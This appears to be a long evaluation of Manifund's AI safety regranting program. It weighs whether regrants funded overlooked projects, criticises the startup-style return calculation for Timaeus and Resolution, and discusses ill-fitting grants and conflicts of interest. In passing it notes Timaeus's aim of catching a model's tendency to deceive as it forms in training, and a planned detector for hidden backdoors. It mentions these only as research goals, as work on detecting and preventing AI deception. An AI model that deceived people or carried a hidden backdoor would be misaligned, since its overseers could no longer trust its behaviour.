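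If this second-hand account is right, the largest funder had noticed ChinaTalk and liked it, but didn't have time for a small grant. That is a good argument for small budgets, but a weaker one for the value of regrantors' private knowledge, since a newsletter with 26,000 subscribers wasn't hard to find.

Manifund was also not ChinaTalk's first outside funder, although it later wrote that it was. Marginal Revolution's *The third cohort of Emergent Ventures recipients* (2019) lists a grant to Schneider for "newsletter and podcast and writing work" from Emergent Ventures, a program run by the economist Tyler Cowen. Schneider's 2023 proposal said only that ChinaTalk had no outside funding at the time, which is consistent with an old grant having run out. So another program that backs individuals had found Schneider more than four years before Manifund did.

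The effect of the money is harder to judge. Schneider had asked for $150,000, including $85,000 for a full-time researcher on China and AI safety, and got about a quarter of the total. The regrants let Schneider do less paid consulting. By 2025 ChinaTalk had 51,000 subscribers and had published an English translation of an interview with the head of DeepSeek, well before most Western media noticed the company. But its audience had grown by 140% in the year before the proposal, so much of the later growth would probably have happened anyway. Becker was "more bearish" by the time of a second grant, though still in favour. The two totals for ChinaTalk differ by $1,000, perhaps because one omits a separate $1,000 payment listed on Becker's Manifund profile.

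#### People who hadn't asked

In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long proposed to spend five weeks on research instead of interviews, job applications and fundraising. Becker estimated that those activities took about 20 hours a week, rounded the total up to 120 hours and paid $60 an hour. The idea for the grant came up because the two had been housemates for a couple of months earlier that year, which Becker disclosed. A foundation would not have had this way of learning that a leading expert on AI consciousness was unsure whether to ask AI companies for access to their models.

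But Becker's first reservation was that Long didn't really need the money. Five other donations added $4,820 to Becker's grant, and Long apparently left the money on Manifund for some months, which fits that reservation. Long's account there lists the donations as about three years old and the withdrawal as a little over two. Still, Long may have found it easier to put off a job search knowing that the money was there.

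No large funder is known to have rejected Long, and one purpose of the grant was to save him from applying to any. There is stronger evidence that funders had neglected his subject. When Longview Philanthropy announced a funding program on digital sentience in 2025, it said the area had been "seriously overlooked" for years. Longview was also one of the later funders of Eleos AI.

Long used the time to finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether AI systems' reports about themselves can be evidence of their moral status. They were already working on it when Becker made the grant. Eleos followed a year later and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare. The $7,200 may have helped Long reach that work sooner, but it was a small factor.

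The shallow review is the clearest case of a large funder overlooking a project. Open Philanthropy gave its $5,000 only after Matt Putz came across the proposal in a forum post, though it turned down the version for policymakers, so it hadn't simply overlooked that part. The evidence is unusually good because Open Philanthropy gave money once it learned of the proposal, but only a few thousand dollars were at stake.

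#### Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom

Neuronpedia began as a game in which players guessed what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Its founder, Johnny Lin, had built a working version before asking for money, although Manifund has written that it "started as a $2500 Manifund proposal". Chen granted him $2,500 retroactively for work that Chen thought would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the market. Chen admired the website and Lin's record of finishing apps, but had little idea whether the game would help AI safety. Another commenter doubted that naming neurons would help at all.

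Soon afterwards, Lin received approval for a grant from "EV" and reduced the Manifund request by $25,000, according to the comments under Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. A later forum post by Neuronpedia mentions a three-month grant from "an EA fund", so EV is probably Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. Lin has acknowledged that Manifund was first, but it was probably ahead by weeks rather than months, and the other grant was about ten times as large.

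Chen funded an earlier version of Neuronpedia than the one Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Lin dropped the game and worked with Bloom to build a shared platform for sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. Chen has called the regrant one of his "most prescient", and it was a good bet on Lin, but it didn't solve the funding problem. By February 2024 Lin had spent all the grants, was paying the bills personally and was looking for $250,000 for the year. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) then provided funding. SFF recommended $133,000 that year for Decode Research, whose projects include Bloom's SAE Lens. This is probably the SFF support for Neuronpedia that Manifund mentions.

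Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when Abramovitch's grant paid for another six. He helped DeepMind with Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. If Lightspeed's grant for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study" went to the same person, he would have received money from Jaan Tallinn that year even without Manifund. But Lightspeed was also an attempt to find people like Bloom, so its grant wouldn't show that established funders had noticed him.

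#### Apollo and WMDP

Large funders had already found Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had given it about $2 million before Manifund's $335,000 regrant, and SFF's tables list another $643,000 for it in the second half of 2023. Manifund calls this regrant less exciting than its others for that reason. Apollo has since grown from eight people to about 40 and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The regrant may have helped it grow faster.

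It is harder to say whether other funders missed WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Hendrycks funded. Manifund doesn't mention whether WMDP's creators had asked anyone else for money. Hendrycks told Manifund that the grant had "similar characteristics" to a later one for a project he was advising at his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. If WMDP had equally close ties to the center, the center might have been able to pay for it, since SFF recommended $909,000 for the center in late 2023. Other researchers have used WMDP, which suggests that the grant was a good one, but another funder might have made it too.

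### Checking the 20 largest projects of 2025

Manifund chose those cases because they had turned out well. A fairer check is to take the 20 projects that received the most in the 2025 cycle, whatever became of them, and look for each one in SFF's recommendations from 2019 to 2026. Together they received about $1.54 million, or 78% of the cycle's money. Eight of them appear in SFF's tables:

| Project | Regranted | When | SFF recommendations |
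|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | February 2026 | 2025: $103,000. 2026: none |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | June 2025 – January 2026 | Every year since 2019. 2025: $661,000, plus up to $650,000 in matching. 2026: $3.19 million, plus up to $493,000 in matching |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | June 2025 | 2024: $294,000. None since |
| Feature film | $100,000 | August 2025 | 2026: $26,000 for research led by Petr Salaba, apparently the filmmaker |
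| AI Digest | $97,000 | June – December 2025 | 2025: $170,000. 2026: $298,000. Both to its parent, Sage Future |
| CaML, which works on AI's treatment of animals | $30,000 | November 2025 | 2025: $20,000, plus up to $63,000 in matching. 2026: $457,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $28,000 | June 2026 | 2024: $520,000. 2025: $583,000, plus up to $200,000 in matching. 2026: $807,000 |
| PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation | $25,000 | December 2025 | 2023: $186,000. 2025: $20,000, plus up to $994,000 in matching. 2026: $82,000, plus up to $482,000 in matching |

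SFF had funded five of these (Forethought, Lightcone, Apart, Tarbell and PIBBSS) in an earlier year than their first regrant of the cycle. These five received $668,000, or 44% of the money that went to the 20 projects. AI Digest and CaML first appear in SFF's tables in 2025, the same year as their regrants. SFF lists rounds rather than dates, so it isn't clear whether its support or the regrants came first. The film appears in SFF's tables only after its regrant.

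The other 12 projects, which received $640,000, don't appear at all. They include Lyptus Research, the acausal research, the Asterisk fellowship, a collection of AI tests called Inspect Evals, and several grants to individuals. Most of the projects were therefore new to SFF, but the largest sums tended to go to organisations it already knew.

Absence from SFF's tables is weak evidence that large funders missed a project. The tables list only successful applicants, so they don't show whether SFF rejected a project or the project never applied. SFF also mostly supports organisations, and someone who needs $32,000 for a career change would more naturally apply to the LTFF. Some of the 12 also weren't obscure. Four regrantors gave $10,000 each to Transluce, an AI oversight research group, in March 2026, so it was evidently well known among them.

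Searching for projects by name can miss grants and produce false matches. AI Digest is easy to overlook because SFF lists its parent organisation, and other projects may be listed under names that don't resemble their Manifund titles. Open Philanthropy once gave about $349,000 to the Forethought Foundation for academic research on global priorities, but that may not be the same organisation as the Forethought that regrantors funded.

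The bigger gap is Coefficient Giving, which spends far more than SFF and could have funded any of the 12. None of the 20 projects is among the 25 newest grants it listed in April 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, but that list is far too short to rule anything out. The list does show that the largest funder sometimes makes very small grants, even if Muehlhauser didn't have time for ChinaTalk's request. Two individuals had received $8,500 each for exploratory work on Indian social welfare policy, and an Oxford AI safety group had received $18,309 for office access.

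#### Projects that funders knew but didn't fully fund

Previous SFF support doesn't make a regrant redundant. Apart had received $294,000 in SFF's 2024 round but was about to run out of money in June 2025, and it hasn't appeared in SFF's tables since. SFF may have turned it down, or Apart may not have applied. Either way, regrantors replaced some of the money from SFF, which already knew Apart, rather than discovering Apart.

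SFF's matching pledges, which it pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere, complicate the picture further. In 2025 SFF offered PIBBSS $20,000 outright and up to $994,000 in matching, so Leech's $25,000 that December may have brought in more money from SFF, unless PIBBSS was going to raise enough to claim the full match anyway. The same is true of the regrants to CaML and Lightcone that winter.

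Lightcone is the best example of a funding gap that may have been due to reputation or politics, and of how quickly such a gap can close. The regrantors who mentioned its trouble with the usual funders didn't name them, but Coefficient Giving is an obvious candidate. In December 2025 and January 2026, three regrantors gave Lightcone a total of $125,000. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, then joined SFF's 2026 round as a funder, and $3,011,000 of his money went to Lightcone, about 24 times the regrantors' total.

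Even if Coefficient Giving was one of the funders that wouldn't support Lightcone, its main donor, Moskovitz, was willing to do so when SFF's evaluators recommended it. The regrants helped Lightcone in the meantime, but there is no evidence that they changed his mind.

### Why the evidence can't settle the question

Manifund's most-used evidence is later funding, which can support opposite conclusions. Coefficient Giving's funding of ChinaTalk suggests that Becker was right about its quality, but also that Coefficient Giving might have found it without Becker. A project that no large funder ever supports may be good but overlooked, or it may be poor. It is therefore hardest to confirm the value of the regrantors' projects that large funders never supported.

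The successes are a selected group too. For its 2026 fundraising post, Manifund asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to rank past regrants in retrospect, and used the top five and the eighth as its headline cases. They cover seven recipients, counting Bloom and Neuronpedia separately, out of at least 113 projects funded in 2023 and 2024. Highlighting them is reasonable, since a few big successes can justify a program that takes risks. But anyone choosing from more than 100 projects with hindsight would probably find several that had later raised a lot of money, even if the regrantors had no special skill.

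Manifund could create a comparison group by tracking the proposals on its site that almost got a regrant and counting how many went ahead with other money. If most of them did, regrants probably make less difference than the success stories suggest. The comparison would be imperfect because regrantors presumably fund the proposals they think are best, and those would also be the easiest to fund elsewhere. Manifund could reduce this problem by choosing at random among a few proposals that its regrantors rated about equally. The Future Fund assigned some of its regranting roles at random, but it collapsed before it could carry out its planned systematic review.

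Most of the accounts also come from people with a reason to praise the program. Manifund is raising money for it, and its grantees may want more funding. The mistake about ChinaTalk's first funding is probably innocent, but it makes the regrant look more like a discovery. The regrantors' original comments are more convincing because they wrote them before knowing the results and included their doubts. Becker's admission that Long didn't need the money is more informative for a donor than Long's later thanks.

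### Does Lightspeed's record allow a test?

Lightspeed's record allows only a rough answer. Four of its largest grants went to organisations whose history with SFF can be at least partly traced. FAR.AI, which got $473,000 from Lightspeed, already had about $3.1 million in recommendations from SFF's round in the first half of 2023. Palisade Research did not appear in SFF's tables before the second round of 2023 but has appeared in every main round since, so Lightspeed may have been early to fund it. Orthogonal, Lightspeed's largest recipient, got $55,000 from SFF in late 2023 and nothing after that. The LTFF had received $2.1 million in SFF recommendations in 2021.

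These cases are weak evidence of what large funders missed, because Tallinn was the main donor to both Lightspeed and SFF. When Lightspeed funded someone SFF hadn't, different evaluators had found a new use for the same donor's money. A Lightspeed recipient might also be missing from SFF's late 2023 round either because SFF's recommenders weren't interested or because Lightspeed had already given as much as they would have.

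Even this check is mostly impossible for the 68 recipients listed only by a short label, because an outsider would first have to identify them and then ask where else they had applied. Lightspeed's application files might contain some of the answers, and its rejected applicants would make a better comparison group than anything Manifund has published. Lightspeed couldn't afford to fund everything that met Habryka's standard, so some good applicants must have received nothing or less than they needed. What happened to them would show how much Lightspeed's money mattered to the rest.

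## Can one grant, to Timaeus, justify the whole Manifund program?

In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors began funding a small research project that became the AI safety group Timaeus. Three years later, its researchers helped found an organisation with a $160 million grant. Manifund argues that its regrantors' $143,200 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the regranting program's $5.2 million budget to date. The argument relies on hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. In its 2026 fundraising post, Manifund wrote that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program."

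### A six-month project

Most interpretability researchers try to understand how a trained neural network works. Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues wanted to watch the network while it was still learning. They suspected that many of its important parts form abruptly, in what they called phase transitions, as when water freezes. For example, early in training, language models fairly suddenly learn to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. If a tendency to deceive also formed abruptly, researchers might be able to notice it and intervene. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) sets out this agenda, which draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn.

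Their proposal on Manifund covered the first six months. They planned to look for transitions in models whose inner structure researchers already partly understood, then check whether the parts that formed matched the ones in the finished model. The work would produce papers and a clear idea of whether the approach was worth pursuing. They had no other money yet but had applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

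Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training program, was the main funder. Ryan Kidd gave $20,000, Marcus Abramovitch gave $10,000, and Hubinger and Rachel Weinberg gave the rest. Manifund (2025) wrote that it was less excited by Hubinger's grant to MATS than by his grants to people he had mentored there, who had less money and were less visible.

The other regrantors knew less about the research. Abramovitch, writing on Manifund, did not feel equipped to judge the theory, but liked the team and wanted to get it past a $125,000 threshold. Kidd, who also knew Hoogland from MATS, did not feel able to fully grasp the research direction and cited Hubinger's endorsement. Kidd also explained the amount in a Manifund comment. A paper would cost about $40,000, so $20,000 would pay for half of one, and the team needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. So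 probably only one or two of the project's four backers had an informed opinion about the science.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

The team announced itself as Timaeus that October and held its first conference in November. By early 2024, Timaeus considered the basic premises of its agenda validated. Richardson admitted to only a shallow understanding of the main idea but agreed that it seemed to hold up. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher with more expertise, later reviewed the agenda favourably on LessWrong.

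A second Timaeus proposal on Manifund did less well. The group asked for $670,000 and got $80,680. *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that one of the four planned projects led to a position paper and a conference paper, and that parts of another went into a paper funded by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Timaeus never built its detector for hidden backdoors, though someone else succeeded with a similar idea, and it didn't do the fourth project. This is a fairly ordinary record for exploratory research, especially with 12% of the requested budget.

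In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a friend's startup was already called Sequent, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution aims to give people better reasons to believe that the system will be safe. Its *Sequent scale and automation* names seven founders, four of them from Timaeus. But Resolution's research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, who came from AISI.

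Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the grant. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs.

The known funding for Timaeus, mostly from Manifund's account and the tables of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, grew unevenly before that:

| Year | Funding |
|---|---|
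| 2023 | $143,200 from Manifund regrantors, $455,000 from SFF, and a Lightspeed grant |
| 2024 | $343,000 from SFF, and $80,680 through the second Manifund project |
| 2025 | $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving, and $70,000 from SFF plus up to $206,000 in matching |
| 2026 | $513,000 from SFF plus up to $316,000 in matching, and a part in Resolution's $160 million |

### How Manifund gets to 53

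Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It makes the calculation in three steps:

1. Credit Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
2. Divide that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a return of about 53 times.
3. Multiply the regrantors' $143,200 by 53, which gives $7.6 million.

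This is the same as saying that the regrantors supplied 24% of the 2023 money and so deserve 24% of the $32 million. To cover the $5.2 million budget, the multiplier has to be slightly more than 36.

Manifund states two of its assumptions. It treats all donations in a year as a single funding round, and it supposes that donors buy the same amount of imaginary "impact equity" every year. The calculation also needs several others:

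- Later donors don't dilute the stakes of earlier ones.
- Timaeus deserves a fifth of the credit for Resolution's grant.
- Resolution will receive the conditional $52 million.
- Timaeus raised nothing else in 2023.
- The size of a grant measures an organisation's value, as a funding round does for a company.
- The regrants deserve credit in proportion to their size, whatever would have happened without them.

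Some of these make a large difference to the result, even without questioning the comparison to a startup:

| Change to the calculation | Multiplier | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | 133 | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 | $3.8 million |
| Only the committed $108 million counts | 36 | Just under $5.2 million |
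| Donors buy 20% of Timaeus in new shares each year | 27 | $3.9 million |

Manifund calls its 20% figure conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. That seems fair by headcount, though Irving may have mattered more to the funder than other team members did. The break-even share is just under 14%.

Dilution is a more serious omission. When a startup issues new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of the company. If donors had bought 20% of Timaeus in new shares in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept only about half of their original stake. The regrants would then fall short of $5.2 million, as they would with any annual dilution above about 12%. But counting a whole year as one round probably understates the regrantors' return, because the first money into a risky project would normally buy a cheaper stake than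 money that arrives a few months later.

The 2023 total also looks too low. The regrants and SFF's $455,000 account for all but $1,500 of it, so the total apparently leaves out Lightspeed's grant. If that grant was more than about $280,000, adding it would be enough to bring the multiplier below 36.

### What if the regrants only saved a few months?

If Timaeus would never have existed without the regrants, the regrantors could claim much more than 24% of the $32 million, because all of it would have depended on them. If there was only some chance that Timaeus would have failed without them, they could claim a share equal to that chance. A chance of about 16% is enough to reach $5.2 million.

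That number isn't absurdly high. Richardson thought the later funding would probably have come anyway, but that is consistent with a 16% chance that it wouldn't have. Still, Timaeus could have missed one grant in 2023 and started anyway. The team had already published its agenda and run a summit with about 40 people in person and 140 online. Daniel Murfet, who first proposed the approach, was a professor. The team had applied to Lightspeed and SFF before the regrants, and both went on to fund it, SFF with more than three times as much as the regrantors. If either had said no, the team could have tried again.

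Hoogland is more favourable to Manifund, crediting the regrants with letting research begin months earlier and helping to persuade SFF. Kidd thought at the time that Open Philanthropy and SFF were more reluctant to fund the project than Manifund or Lightspeed, or at least slower, so SFF's support may not have been certain. But none of this comes from SFF's recommenders, who would know best. Hubinger could also have recommended Hoogland to them without spending anything, though people probably take a recommendation more seriously when it comes with money.

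The regrants therefore most likely let Timaeus start earlier. Three months earlier is a reasonable guess, since SFF's money came later that fall. If each month of delay would have made Timaeus's $32 million share 1% less valuable, the regrants added 3% of it, or about $1 million. That is nearly seven times what they cost, which would make this an excellent grant, but it is less than a fifth of the program's budget. To cover the whole budget, each month of delay would have to reduce the share's value by more than 5%.

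Manifund thinks months may be worth that much. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research, and concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is really valuable. That would follow if a three-month head start in 2023 lasted until AI research was automated, but it may not have. Resolution's founders attribute their timing to recent progress in AI, as coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025 and models began to do serious mathematics. If Timaeus had started in November 2023 instead of August, the founders might well have launched Resolution in the same month, with slightly less research behind them.

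### Money raised and good done

Even if we knew exactly who caused the $160 million in funding, we would still not know how much it would improve safety. Investors in a startup pay for a share of future profits, so a high price suggests that they expect it to earn more than it spends. A grant mostly pays for costs, and Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing and pay salaries well above nonprofit norms. If the same research needed twice as much computing power and Coefficient Giving agreed to pay for it, Manifund's multiplier would go up with no gain in safety.

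The multiplier also changes a lot while the early research stays the same. Manifund's method gives a return of about 0.7, a loss, when applied to the known grants of 2024. For 2025 it gives about 6, which would make the regrants worth less than $900,000. Most of the 53 comes from a single funder's decision in 2026, and Resolution says that decision took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

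The grant is still evidence of quality. Coefficient Giving presumably reviewed Timaeus's work and judged the new organisation a better use of $160 million than its other options. But without Timaeus, Coefficient Giving would still have had the money and might have spent it on Irving's team or other safety work. The gain is the difference between what Resolution achieves and what that other work would have achieved, which could be large but is certainly less than the whole grant.

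Resolution's founders describe their research as a portfolio of bets that could all fail, and they note that no existing alignment theory nonprofit, including Timaeus, has yet affected how companies build the most advanced models. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, but it can't show what behaviour to aim for, which is one reason the two teams joined forces. The founders also worry about hiring experienced researchers whom other groups need and leaving fewer opportunities for people early in their careers, effects that are left out when a return is calculated from the grant's size.

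The regrants paid for a promising test of an unusual idea, and the researchers learned enough to continue. That is a good result for $143,200. The case that this result alone was worth $5.2 million is much harder to make, and so far it depends mainly on what Resolution will do.

### What does one hit say about the next budget?

Hits-based giving is a reasonable strategy if a few projects do most of the good. In that case, a donor who judged Manifund by its typical regrant might reject a program that was worth funding for its best regrant.

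But the same logic makes one success weak evidence about the future. Timaeus is one of 201 projects. If one in 201 is the true rate of such successes, a cycle the size of 2025's, with 88 projects, has about a 36% chance of producing another. The true rate could easily be lower. If it were one in 1,000, a program with 201 projects would still have about an 18% chance of containing at least one such success, which its organizers could then cite in their next fundraising post. The next 88 projects would have only about an 8% chance of including another.

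Manifund also points to other successes, including an estimated tenfold return, by its own rough reckoning, on the $335,000 for Apollo Research. These make the program look less dependent on one lucky grant, but they rely on similar comparisons with startup investing.

The calculation also can't show that regranting works better than other ways of giving. It counts all the 2023 donations as one round, so SFF's $455,000 earned the same 53-fold return and would now be worth about $24 million. SFF found Timaeus through the kind of slow, application-based process that regranting is supposed to improve on. If the regrantors did better per dollar, it was because they gave earlier, and the method ignores timing within a year.

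Finally, the conditions behind the 2023 Timaeus grant won't be the same for the next budget. The grant came from Hubinger's knowledge of a former student, when the field had less money, and Hubinger made no regrants in the 2025 cycle. Manifund advises donors to look at who has made the best early grants. By that standard, Timaeus is a good reason to give Hubinger another budget, but a much weaker reason to give budgets to dozens of other people.

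## Which regrants fitted the model badly, and why?

The first grant to Timaeus comes close to Manifund's 2025 description of a good regrant as "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to a project that the regrantor finds through their own network before the large funders know about it. A small recipient has raised less than $1 million, since one that has raised more probably has a fundraiser and is already known to the large funders. A fast grant pays for something that can't wait, such as computing power or a plane ticket.

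In the spring of 2025, Richardson picked out three of the largest regrants that "maybe weren't a good fit": $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI; $250,000 for a publication of the Center for AI Safety; and $100,000 to SaferAI. They totaled $550,000, or about 18% of everything regrantors had given before the 2025 cycle. Richardson, then new to Manifund's staff, called the review "low-confidence, hot takes", and Austin Chen added notes to soften it. Chen didn't think the grants were bad, and thought some recipients deserved far more money, but he asked whether regranting had done anything that a direct donation or a larger funder couldn't.

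### The three grants

Leopold Aschenbrenner's grant to Epoch AI was for the pilot of a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. The proposal on Manifund, *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, is a few sentences long. It lists costs such as access to models, data labelling and part of the researchers' salaries, but not what the benchmark would test. Chen approved it, commenting that it was sparser than Manifund would like but that Epoch didn't want anyone to scoop its work. The approval doesn't fit well with Manifund's usual advice to take confidential proposals elsewhere.

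Richardson disliked the secrecy because it kept other funders from learning about the project, and would have preferred several smaller grants, or at least a second regrantor. Epoch also had money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Aschenbrenner had pointed out that none of it was for this project, but Richardson wondered whether that meant Epoch and its funders valued the project less than Epoch's other work. Epoch AI's *Our funding* strengthens this objection, because it lists $1 million in general support from two other donors in January 2025, the month of the regrant. Epoch could probably have used that money to pay for the pilot, though it would have had to delay something else.

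Richardson also worried that the benchmark might speed up AI development. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, so a hard test with checkable answers can be useful to them. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's earlier benchmark of difficult mathematics, and had access to all of it except a held-back portion. Aschenbrenner saw the new benchmark mainly as a way to forecast when AI might automate AI research, and so give policymakers better warning. Outsiders could hardly weigh the risk against the benefit without knowing what the benchmark was or who would own it.

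The second grant came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and paid for one of the center's own projects. It covered staff and marketing for AI Frontiers, a site with articles on AI safety that launched two weeks before the review with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. Richardson was impressed by the first articles but saw little point in sending the money through a regrantor. Regranting is for donors who trust Hendrycks to find good work by other people, and those who admire the center's own work can give to it directly.

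Hendrycks objected that two weeks was too short to judge AI Frontiers, and that his similar, earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark had had time to prove itself. Manifund has since listed WMDP among its best regrants, so he was right that this kind of grant can turn out well. But Richardson hadn't predicted that AI Frontiers would fail, and its success wouldn't show that it had needed a regrantor to get funded. Richardson did allow that how the site got funded might seem less important if it had a big impact.

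The case against SaferAI is the weakest of the three. SaferAI rates AI companies on how they manage risk and works on European standards. Adam Gleave, who made the grant, had warned on Manifund that it was growing quickly under inexperienced leaders and taking on many kinds of work at once. Richardson concluded that the money would do more for a group held back only by lack of funding, except for any part that might pay a salary to SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants.

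Gleave stood by the grant. He told Manifund that SaferAI had done good work, that very few AI policy groups had made progress in the EU, and that he couldn't think of another in France. SaferAI also couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which makes it a much better candidate for a regrant than Epoch. Still, SaferAI wasn't a private discovery, since Gleave knew Campos only from chats at conferences about twice a year. He hadn't searched widely for alternatives, and claimed only that SaferAI met his general standard for this kind of work.

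### Chen's four warning signs

Chen noticed that each of the three grants was for $100,000 or more, went to an established organisation that already had a lot of money, and came from a single regrantor, who was extremely busy. These features would naturally go together, since the quickest way to spend a big budget is to give it to a well-known organisation. A regrantor who doesn't do this may not spend the budget. Gleave's Manifund profile shows a first budget of $400,000, two grants totalling about $35,500, and the remaining $364,470 going back to Manifund.

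Chen then argued against his own list. Sometimes a regrantor is right to put their whole budget into one project, and sometimes a well-funded organisation can still use the next dollar better than a new organisation can. Most regrants have only one regrantor anyway. Busy people are often busy because they are competent and well connected, and famous regrantors also help Manifund raise money. But that fundraising benefit is a reason to appoint famous people even if they make few good grants.

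In the 2025 cycle, four grants reached $100,000. The table also lists Gavin Leech's two grants for a feature film, which came close to that amount, and combines Joel Becker's two grants to Lyptus Research.

| Regrantor and recipient | Amount | Was the recipient already well funded? | Other regrantors | Regrantor's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda to Forethought | $200,000 | Partly; SFF recommended $103,000 in 2025 | Four | Leads a team at Google DeepMind |
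| Ethan Perez to Forethought | $100,000 | As above | Four | Researcher at Anthropic |
| Joel Becker to Lyptus Research | $150,000 | No, it was a new group | None | Works at METR, which tests AI models |
| Richard Ngo to Apart Research | $100,000 | It had been, but was running out | Three, who gave $15,000 | Independent |
| Gavin Leech to the film | $97,000 | No sign of it | One, who gave $3,000 | Co-founder of Arb Research |

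None of these clearly shows all four signs, partly because budgets were now smaller, so few regrantors could have made a grant like Hendrycks's. Ngo still put 83% of what he gave into Apart, a bigger bet relative to his budget than Gleave's.

A recipient's existing funding seems to be the most important sign of a poor fit. Becker's support for Lyptus was large and came from one person, but the program exists to fund such young groups. Becker also wrote on Manifund that colleagues had very heavily influenced his view of Lyptus, so a grant from one regrantor may reflect several people's opinions. WMDP was another large grant from one busy person, and it went to two students. Lightcone Infrastructure, by contrast, had four regrantors and no single grant above $50,000, so it avoids two of Chen's signs, but SFF had funded it every year since 2019. Of the cycle's 88 projects, 63 had a single regrantor,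 so treating that as a sign of poor fit would flag most of the small grants that Manifund likes.

### When the regrantor has a stake in the project

Manifund asks regrantors to declare romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family ties to a grantee. How much they write varies a lot. Gleave gave $50,000 to Timaeus's second project and disclosed that he advised the group about once a month. He added that Timaeus's founder worked from a co-working space run by his own organisation, FAR.AI, which might earn a little if Timaeus grew. When he made a $25,000 research grant, he noted that the recipient might rent a desk in the co-working space and that he had suggested looking at other offices too.

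Hendrycks's entire conflict-of-interest declaration for AI Frontiers, on Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, is "I will be advising this project." The proposal on the same page lists him first among its team. Aschenbrenner declared no conflicts over Epoch, though the proposal, which he apparently wrote, says its author would help mentor the pilot. Mentoring someone creates a weaker interest than employing them, but it is still a professional tie.

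AI safety is a small field, so the people who can judge a project tend to know whoever is running it. This is the usual defence, and it is a good reason to tolerate Gleave's links to Timaeus. It doesn't cover AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks was in effect on both sides of the grant. Disclosure also helps mainly later donors, because the current donor has already given the money.

At SFF, by contrast, evaluators declare their conflicts and the other evaluators vote on whether they should sit out, according to a comment on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* by someone who works on SFF's software. Doing this for every $5,000 regrant would be excessive, but Manifund could require an unconnected regrantor to approve any grant that a regrantor makes to their own organisation. This rule would have applied to AI Frontiers and left most other grants as quick as before.

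### Waiting for someone else to pay

Regrantors can also hold back on projects they like. Chen remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research in 2023, when everyone thought both were obviously good but nobody knew whose budget should pay. This is a strange problem for a program meant to avoid donor chicken. It is worse when a project is an obvious choice, because each regrantor can reasonably expect another to fund it.

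Chen responds that regrantors should think like angel investors, who compete to get into a good company early. The comparison is imperfect because an investor who waits may miss out on the shares, while a regrantor who waits keeps the budget and often sees the project funded anyway. An early regrantor can instead gain a reputation for spotting good projects, and perhaps a bigger budget from Manifund the next year.

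Deadlines used to make the waiting worse, as in the rush of December 2023. *An Opinionated Review* pointed out that applicants couldn't predict such a jump in their chances. This problem seems to have eased, since regrantors gave only about 13% of the 2025 cycle's money in its last three months.

### People the regrantors don't know

When regrantors fund their acquaintances, people outside the network lose out. When Manifund launched, a commenter objected that it seemed to have no regrantors from Africa or Latin America and few from Asia, so they might all end up finding the same projects. One regrantor replied that they lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect on what I choose to fund". This answers the complaint about missing regrantors, but it also suggests that recruiting regrantors from more regions wouldn't help much by itself.

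Rachel Weinberg, who was building the site, largely accepted the criticism. She wrote on Manifund that much of the unhappiness about funding came from how hard funding was to get without connections in the San Francisco Bay Area. She was disappointed that the first group barely represented even the UK.

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund, but regrantors don't have to read it. *An Opinionated Review* criticises Manifund for not making this clear to applicants or publishing their odds of getting funded. Its author estimated that about two-thirds of the open proposals had no funding, and that many of the others had only a trivial amount. The author has helped a number of organisations raise about $2 million in total, including from some of the funders reviewed, and so sees the process largely from the applicant's side.

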